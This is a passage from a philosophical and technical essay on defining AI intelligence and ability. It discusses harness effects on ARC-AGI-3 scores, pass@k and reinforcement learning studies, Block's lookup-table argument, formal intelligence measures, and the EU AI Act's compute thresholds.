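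GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a good test of this rule. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations ("compaction").

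| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter | Cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, and the adapter run cost less.

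According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness score shows how models from different companies compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize will now publish both scores for each model. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, and says it is not claiming that Astra is such an intelligence.

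In July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that benchmarks rarely measure models in isolation. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says these settings match how it trains its models and how people use them in ChatGPT.

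Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, what belongs to the model depends on whose evaluations we count. While ARC Prize's leaderboard used only the Standard harness, that harness was a fixed point and therefore part of every model on the list. It became a background condition once ARC Prize started varying it, although Astra's weights hadn't changed. If we count everybody's evaluations, the harness was never fixed, so the model is only the network. Harding and Sharadin hold that an ability needs just one suitable set of background conditions, so the 99.9% then shows what Astra can do, and the 62.7% shows how much of that ability remains with a poorer memory. They could accept all this, since they regard the boundary between a model and its background conditions as largely conventional. But their rule can't settle a disagreement between two organisations that hold different things fixed.

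It is more informative to ask what the harness contributes. OpenAI says that the adapter gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, or a condensed version of it, and that the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This is quite unlike an engineer typing a translation into the lookup program's table. An evaluator can also test a different model with the same harness. Sol, with the same two settings, scored only 38.3%. The comparison is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra played a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish, but the settings alone clearly don't produce 99.9%.

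Comparisons between models are misleading if the models use different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large jump.

Other harnesses may supply more help. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is the company's own figure for its product, and what it shows about Opus 5 depends on whether the harness contains help with games of this kind. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes and predict the patrols. ARC Prize describes these results as the combined performance of the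 model and its tools. Astra deserves credit for writing the route-finding program, but the computer did the searching when it ran that program.

### Counting success over many attempts

The standard measure for level 3 is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

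A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of about 18% and a pass@100 of about 87%. Evaluators don't know the true success rate, so they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include at least one correct one. This is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its problems.

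A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@k for large k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 is now 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

### Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or creates them

Many recent gains in mathematics and programming come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes correct attempts more probable and wrong ones less probable. This may increase the frequency of solutions that the original network, the base model, already produced occasionally, or it may add new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the usual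 test, which is that the boundary of the model's ability has moved if, after training, it can solve problems that the base model failed with the same large number of attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning mostly hadn't added new reasoning abilities. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at k = 128. Tests of programming and of problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

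They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. On those problems, its pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 problems kept out of training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They compared the base model with another trained version of it on the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

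On this evidence, reinforcement learning is a form of elicitation, though it takes a lot of compute and loses some rare solutions. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation, clearly beat its base model at every k. The stronger model had supplied problem-solving methods that the base model lacked.

### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

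A success at large k may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one. At a still larger k, success is no evidence of ability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, Harding and Sharadin's random program UNIFORM would produce a particular 200-piece solution about once in 10^940 attempts, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random guessing succeeds if k is astronomically large. They chose values of k that are practical to run.

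They also removed the AIME problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, then checked its reasoning by hand on the hardest remaining problems it had answered correctly. Excluding one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems. The trained model had at least one for four out of six.

It can be hard to judge whether a model's reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's answers as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain things. The model uses a valid method and reaches the right answer, 73, but it makes two addition mistakes that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905.

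Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote the main reply to Yue and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning steps are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up as before. When the steps counted too, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was widest on the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems that the training hadn't covered.

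This is the better measure of ability, since a lucky answer is a coincidence of the kind Harding and Sharadin want to exclude. Its weakness is that the steps have to be marked, and Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model for this. It judged each solution several times, and they inspected doubtful cases by hand. A small model may be too strict with a base model's untidy solutions, and the solution with two cancelling mistakes shows how much can depend on strictness. But leniency towards guesses doesn't explain all their results. At large k, a model trained with reinforcement learning also beat the distilled model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, where a program has to run and pass tests. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other programming models, so how a model is trained probably matters.

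Wen and colleagues' explanation of the gain challenges Yue and colleagues less than their results do. In the 2025 version of the paper, they show why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use sound steps, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. Sound attempts then earn an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.18 for all attempts, so training makes them more common. But this mechanism amplifies sound reasoning that the model already produces, so it would have nothing to amplify if none of the attempts were sound.

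### Newer evidence that the boundary can move

Longer training may add abilities the base model lacked. The usual example is ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported lasting gains over the base model on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaus on others. The survey says that conflicting findings often reflect how well the base model already suited the task.

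Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a reason why pass@256 could fall even if a model were learning new solutions. In their set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one is right, the chance of success per attempt is roughly 1/8, and pass@256 is already nearly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

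They then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. The newly solved problems are evidence that training added solutions, though 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

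Their second experiment changed the training to use only problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The model received no correct solutions to those problems, so training could only make its wrong attempts less likely. By the usual test, this training created an ability, but it looks much more like removing obstacles than teaching.

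The gains were also small. Chen and colleagues' full method, which built on this idea, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it scored within half a point of the base model.

Studies of what happens inside the networks also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the final choice of output but didn't reshape the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found mostly amplification, but it identified 13 internal features whose role in reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and significant by the end. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests how both findings could be right. Models rely on the base model's features and improve mainly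 on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what they solve, but they forget some easy ones in the process.

Together, these studies suggest that the reinforcement learning they examined mostly makes existing abilities reliable and sometimes adds a little new ability. Most of this research uses models of up to 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive, so it is weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

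### Where to set the limit

The content of new data is a better guide than its amount to whether the data elicit an ability or teach one. If the railway's staff wrote to each other in a private code whose key fit on one page, the model couldn't read their letters without the key, but it might read them all if that page were in the prompt or the fine-tuning data. The key would supply information that the task requires and the model lacked, although the model must already have known how to apply a key. One page can therefore add an ability, while the 17,000 problems used to train DAPO-Qwen-32B may largely have strengthened reasoning that was already there.

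Cost is easier to measure, but a limit based on cost would make some abilities observable without any change to the base model. Wen and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on solutions from models trained at enormous cost can reproduce those models' ability to handle new problems. The same improvement to a base model was therefore expensive before anyone had run the reinforcement learning and cheap once the solutions existed. Cost is still worth reporting alongside the result because it indicates how likely people are to bring an ability out.

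A third possibility is to allow whatever a realistic user could do. This fits the requirement that people must be able to achieve the conditions, but GPT-6 Astra's skill at writing exploits shows that we have to specify which user. OpenAI's testers can switch off the safeguards, and perhaps a thief who stole the weights could too, but an ordinary customer can't. A regulator worried about theft should use the thief's conditions. But if the thief were a government with a large data centre, those conditions would include extensive further training, and there would again be no limit.

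Evaluators can learn more by repeating the intervention on a weaker model, much as they can put a different model in the same harness. Suppose the railway's model learns to redesign timetables from 200 examples. If a much weaker model learns to do it equally well from the same examples, they probably taught most of the skill. If the weaker model learns almost nothing from them, the railway's model must already have had most of the ability. Many results will fall in between, and the evaluator can then report how much each model improved.

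## Whether intelligence is defined by what a system has done or by what it could do

The railway's language model and the lookup program have the same record. If intelligence were defined only by what a system has done, they would be equally intelligent, but few people would say they are. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block worked through a series of better definitions, each depending less on the record than the one before, and argued that even the best of them fails.

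### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

The crudest definition says that a system is intelligent if and only if it passes the test when someone gives it. Defining a property by the procedure for measuring it is known as operationalism. Edwin Boring did the same for people in 1923 when he wrote, in a line that Legg and Hutter (2007) quote in *Universal Intelligence*, that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Block objects that this makes the test infallible. It would be absurd to ask whether a machine that failed had failed for some irrelevant reason, such as a broken keyboard,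 or whether one that passed was really intelligent. (Turing probably didn't intend a definition. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought that doing well in the test was sufficient for thinking but not necessary.)

In Block's next version, a system is intelligent if it is *disposed* to pass the test. A pass or a failure is then only evidence of that disposition, and either can mislead. But the definition still relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program, written in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. The program was only about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge could also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because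 its style is machine-like.

Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's impression of intelligence. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". Under this definition, a system's intelligence depends partly on how it would reply to remarks that nobody ever makes. The definition can therefore distinguish the two railway systems by how they would reply to "Please translate this letter", even if no passenger ever types it.

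However, some intelligent beings aren't disposed to reply sensibly, such as a paralysed person or a machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. Block therefore replaces "disposition" with "capacity". Roughly, a disposition is a set of statements of the form "if this input occurs, this output follows". A capacity's statements also include an internal state, as in "if the system is in this state and this input occurs, this output follows". For a person, the state might include working muscles and a wish to cooperate. For a machine, it might be only that the fuses are intact. This change deals with many of the masks that cause trouble for the conditional analysis of ability. For example, the railway's product isn't disposed to translate letters, because its instructions limit it to timetables, but the model inside it has the capacity to translate them.

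The definition now needs some limit on which internal states count. Block warns against saying that a person has the capacity to do whatever it is possible for him to do. Block distinguishes the capacities someone has from those that person *might have had*. Jimmy Carter, for example, would have had the capacity to bear children if surgeons had given him a womb. Extensive further training raises the same problem for AI, because success afterward shows only what the original model might have become.

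Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, prefer the term "disposition" to "capacity", because "capacity" can imply a minimum standard of performance. Someone who makes bad pancakes can still make pancakes, and they want a definition of intelligence to cover every level of performance, from dismal to the best possible. But they agree that intelligence includes what a system could do as well as what it has done. A student who is good at maths, for example, could solve some problems she has never seen.

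### The lookup-table machine

Block then describes a machine that has the full capacity. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

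The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

Block's machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. Block nevertheless says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This implies that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, although only one is intelligent.

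Block supports this with the story of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the man's moves are not evidence of his own intelligence. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its processing would still be so simple, so copying doesn't fully explain what is wrong with it.

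Psychologism doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do. If Martians wrote good scientific papers and made enjoyable films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. Block rules out at least one kind of process without saying what all intelligent processes have in common.

Nobody could build the full machine. Block imagines an objector who calculates that an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones, could go 10^1500 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. Another objection is that the machine would run out of replies if the judge kept going after an hour. Block answers that people have limits too, and few could pass a test that lasted ninety years.

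Daniel Dennett suggested adding a condition to the definition: the system must avoid an explosion in the resources it needs as the task gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. A cleverly trimmed table might meet it if postponing the explosion is enough, but human beings might not if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

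*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) expresses a condition of this kind as a number. A table's "intelligence density" is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries divided by the number of bits needed to store them. With 10,000 entries of 100 bits each, the railway's table would have a density of 13.3/1,000,000, or about 0.00001. A table with one reply for every possible 100-word conversation, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10^400 entries and a density of around 10^−400. This gives the verdict Block wants, but it requires counting what is inside the machine, so it doesn't help someone who wants to define intelligence by behaviour alone.

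### Ben-Yami's reply

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but says this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He therefore thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism. He compares the machine to a man who woos someone with poetry that another man whispers to him. We can refuse to credit the suitor with the poetry without knowing anything about his brain.

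I think this dispute depends mostly on what counts as behaviour. If behaviour includes where the words came from, the suitor and the machine both behave faultily. Block would say that where the words came from is a fact about how the behaviour was produced, and he and Ben-Yami would then differ mainly over what to call it. If behaviour means only typed replies to typed remarks, the machine's replies are sensible by construction, and it is hard to find anything wrong with them. The table that arose by accident is also a difficult case for the comparison with the suitor, since nobody thought of its replies.

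Whether or not Block is right, observable behaviour is a better basis for defining intelligence than observed behaviour. Neither his argument nor Ben-Yami's reply supports defining intelligence by what a system has already done. If Block is right, observable behaviour is still not enough, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes his example only as a "putative" knockdown objection.

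### Whether language models are lookup tables

The argument has less force against systems that people can build. No complete table of answers could exist, so sensible answers to a very wide range of unforeseen questions are good evidence that a system is doing more than looking them up. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't supply 13 × 12. But it cites evidence that large models can store individual inputs with their outputs, so a correct answer to a familiar question may come from something like a table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that research into the models' internal computations makes it "increasingly untenable" to regard them as versions of Block's machine.

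In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) thinks that interpretability research is necessary. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes one of these tests, psychologists already have good reason to believe that her brain works much like an adult's. They have no comparable background knowledge about a language model, which has also been trained on a large part of the internet.

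A purely behavioural investigation can expose a mimic. Clever Hans, a horse who lived over a century ago, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with and without blinkers, and with different questioners. They found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was reading people's unintentional cues. They discovered this from his behaviour alone, by testing him in conditions that his ordinary performances had never included.

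Grzankowski argues that some mimics would pass even this kind of investigation. He borrows Bender and Koller's example of a superintelligent octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and answers both of them. Unlike Block's machine, the octopus is flexible. Yet Grzankowski doesn't think it knows English, because the meaning of the signal "coconut" never affects how it handles the signal. He thinks intelligence requires sensitivity to meaning, and expects to find evidence of it by looking inside a model. He accepts that this requirement is controversial. The octopus is a less convincing example of a mimic than Block's machine, since many people would say that anything able to keep up such conversations, whatever the castaways asked, had learned something about coconuts.

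*Agentic Large Language Models* leaves open whether the processes behind such behaviour should be described in the terms we use for human thought. Sritriratanarak and Garcia want black-box testing to be enough to determine whether a system is intelligent. Block's machine would then have to count as intelligent, unless their requirement that a system also learns excludes it.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

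Legg and Hutter also base their definition on behaviour, and they express what a system would do as a number. After comparing ten definitions by psychologists, they settle on an informal one, on which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals across "a wide range of environments". They therefore treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and reasoning, without specifying which ones a system needs.

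In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives perceptions in return, including numerical rewards. The rewards take the place of instructions, since we can't explain a task to every machine any more than we can to a rat. The formula for the agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
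- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent would collect in μ on average, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. It measures how complex the environment is.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
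- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

V is what the agent *would* collect if someone put it in the environment. The formula doesn't depend on whether anyone has.

Suppose there were only three environments, with the invented values below. (Real environments would take far longer programs to generate, so their weights would be tiny.)

| Environment | K | Weight | V for the language model | V for the lookup program |
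|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering timetable questions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Translating letters | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Redesigning the timetable | 3 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Score, Υ | | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Someone who has only the railway's logs knows only the first row, which contributes 0.5 to each score. The other two environments together could add between 0 and 0.375, so that person can conclude only that each system scores between 0.5 and 0.875. If we scored the systems only on the environment they had been tried in, both would get full marks.

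Testing the language model on translation would narrow its range to between 0.7 and 0.825. Evaluators can therefore also use the formula to choose the next test, which is the one with the most weight. The real measure covers infinitely many environments, so no finite series of tests can determine a score exactly, though a finite series could in principle leave only a little weight untested.

The result also depends on the weights. If timetable questions were the most complex environment and redesigning the timetable the simplest, their weights would swap, and the logs would be consistent with any score from 0.125 to 0.875. The language model's score would fall to 0.525, even though it would do the same things. The full theory has a similar problem, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for redesigning timetables,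 that environment would be very simple.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify the weights. This objection doesn't affect the case for counting untried environments, because the railway's record is incomplete under any set of weights that gives translation some importance.

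The score is also hard to calculate. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that it is only asymptotically computable: a computer can get closer and closer to the value, but there is no way to know how close it has come. Their approximation averages the agent's results over environments sampled at random from a simple programming language. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the measure to define progress in AI, but calls an agent's score "hypothetical".

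The measure can't exclude Block's machine either. A large enough finite table of actions could get arbitrarily close to any agent's score, because beyond some point the remaining environments carry almost no weight and the remaining rewards are almost zero. Legg and Hutter can accept this, since they define intelligence by its effects, but anyone persuaded by Block will see it as a fault.

They do exclude one kind of hidden intelligence, that of an agent with no goal, or no wish to use its intelligence in a way that affects its surroundings. They call such intelligence "unobservable" and "of no practical consequence". The railway's language model isn't like this, since it would translate a letter for anyone who asked it directly.

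Unlike Legg and Hutter, Barack and Jaegle attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. They compare the agent to one part of an electrical circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket can together light a bulb, but none of them can do it alone. On this view, GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 belong to two different systems, because the harness is part of the system that has the ability. This fits the results well, but it makes it harder to say what a developer has built before anyone uses the model. One could answer by listing the contexts in which the model would succeed, but that comes close to attributing an observable ability to the model itself.

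### Chollet's definition by learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rejects lists of present abilities, whether or not the system has shown them. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. Leaving out several details, the contribution of one task is

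difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at redesigning timetables, the first after 10 more units of experience and the second after 990. If the difficulty of generalising is the same, the first scores 1/20 and the second 1/1,000. Their observed and observable abilities are now identical, but the first system is fifty times as intelligent on this task.

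Chollet's reason is that developers can make a system perform well at almost any fixed task by giving it enough data or hand-written rules, even if it can do little else. The skill may then reflect the developers' intelligence rather than the system's, which is close to what Block says about his machine and its programmers. But Chollet reaches that conclusion without examining the system's internal workings. A table of answers scores zero for learning, however many answers it holds, because it learns nothing from new examples.

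Psychologists had already noticed the same problem in testing people. Legg and Hutter point out that most intelligence tests are static, meaning they measure what a person knows and can solve now. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little education may do badly on them. A dynamic test gives the person a series of problems with feedback after each attempt, and measures how well they adapt. Such tests take more of the tester's time and make it easier for the tester to bias the result, though software could give the tests when the subject is a machine.

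The two definitions differ less than the contrast between abilities and learning suggests. Legg and Hutter's agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn, and it loses rewards while it does. They say that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience rather than intelligence, and that solving it eventually may take no intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might work. But they don't subtract what an agent knew at the start, so an agent with a lot of suitable built-in knowledge can score highly, which Chollet wants to correct for.

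His definition still depends on what a system would do. No passenger has tried to teach the railway's model anything, so the logs don't show how fast it would learn to redesign timetables, just as they don't show its ability to translate. Evaluators could find out with a test such as ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to learn unfamiliar games in few actions. The fraction's denominator would be much harder to measure, because outsiders rarely know everything in a commercial model's training data.

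For some purposes, learning efficiency is also the wrong thing to measure. A hospital that wants letters translated, or a regulator worried about cyberattacks, needs to know whether the model can perform the task. It matters little to either whether the model learned the skill from a thousand examples or a billion.

### Potential and real-world results

Anyone writing a practical definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) faces the same choice between what a system has done and what it could do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes *Levels of AGI*, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. The framework grades systems by how well they perform and how general they are. A "Competent" general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, and "Virtuoso"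 the 99th.

"Levels of AGI" includes the principle of focusing on potential, not deployment. A system qualifies as AGI once it has been shown to do the required tasks at a given level, even if nobody has released it. The paper contrasts a definition based on how much human labour a system has replaced with one based on how much it could replace. Under the first definition, whether a system counts as AGI would depend on laws, public attitudes and companies' decisions, none of which changes what the system can do. People might also have to release a dangerous system to find out whether it was AGI.

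Morris and colleagues require "potential" to be demonstrated, so a success in the laboratory counts but a developer's confident prediction doesn't. They define a system's level by its observable abilities and accept observed ones as proof. They also acknowledge that users may not get the best performance a system is capable of. DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, might be an expert in theory but only competent in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that produced its best images.

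There is a good case for judging by real-world results instead. A test presents a task that somebody has already defined, whereas a railway planner has to discover that a bridge is closed, get the missing figures from another department and persuade the drivers to accept the new timetable. A system could pass every test of timetable design and still be no use to the planner. Results are also harder to explain away. If a system fails at work, its developer can say that it would have succeeded with a better harness, but there is little reason to believe this until somebody builds one.

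But results depend on things besides the system. Price, regulation and habit can keep a capable system out of use, just as a lack of schooling can hold back a capable person. Success in the world can also be a poor guide to intelligence. Legg and Hutter joke that if we judged intelligence by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

Real-world results are more useful for checking a test than for replacing it. Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905, which had children name parts of the body and remember digits, predicted well how they did at school. People could use that finding without defining intelligence as success at school. Similarly, if systems that scored high on a test of AGI never did useful work, even where people had every chance to use them, that would be a reason to doubt the test.

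*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also takes intelligence and AGI to "concern what systems can do", but it argues that a critical bottleneck is turning the definition of AGI into something people can measure.

### The EU's definition and its compute threshold

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do well, however a company markets it. The full definition, which the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, quotes in *General-purpose AI models*, also requires that developers can build the model into a variety of other systems. The definition isn't purely about ability, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model can therefore come under the definition when it is released, even if its abilities haven't changed. *Recital 99*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu,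 gives large generative models as a typical example.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the more detailed guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. They set an indicative threshold for general-purpose models of 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. The threshold makes it possible to classify most models without a long series of tests.

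The Act places further duties on models with "systemic risk", and compute plays a larger part in identifying them. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of word-pieces in the training data. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion word-pieces, would just pass the threshold.

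The law's standard is the abilities people have recorded in other models, but a new model can meet it before anyone has recorded its own abilities. The compute used in training is an imperfect guide to ability, since two models can use the same amount with very different results. However, a developer can estimate it before training ends, and rules that applied only after a model had shown a dangerous ability might come too late. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics mean it doesn't pose systemic risks.

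The Act also takes some account of real-world use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable, or because it has a significant impact on the internal market for other reasons. Reach is one of the Act's criteria, and the Act presumes a high impact when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer therefore can't avoid the extra duties by limiting a very capable model to a narrow use, and could take them on if a less capable model became popular enough.

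## Why ordinary use and standard tests show less than a system can do

If intelligence depends partly on what a system could do, people need to know how far its record falls short of that, and why. The railway's log misses abilities because passengers asked the language model only about trains. Formal tests also miss abilities, usually for reasons that are harder to see.

### Nobody asks for the ability

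In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported an experiment in which rats knew more about a maze than their behaviour showed. Once a day, they put hungry rats into a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onwards.

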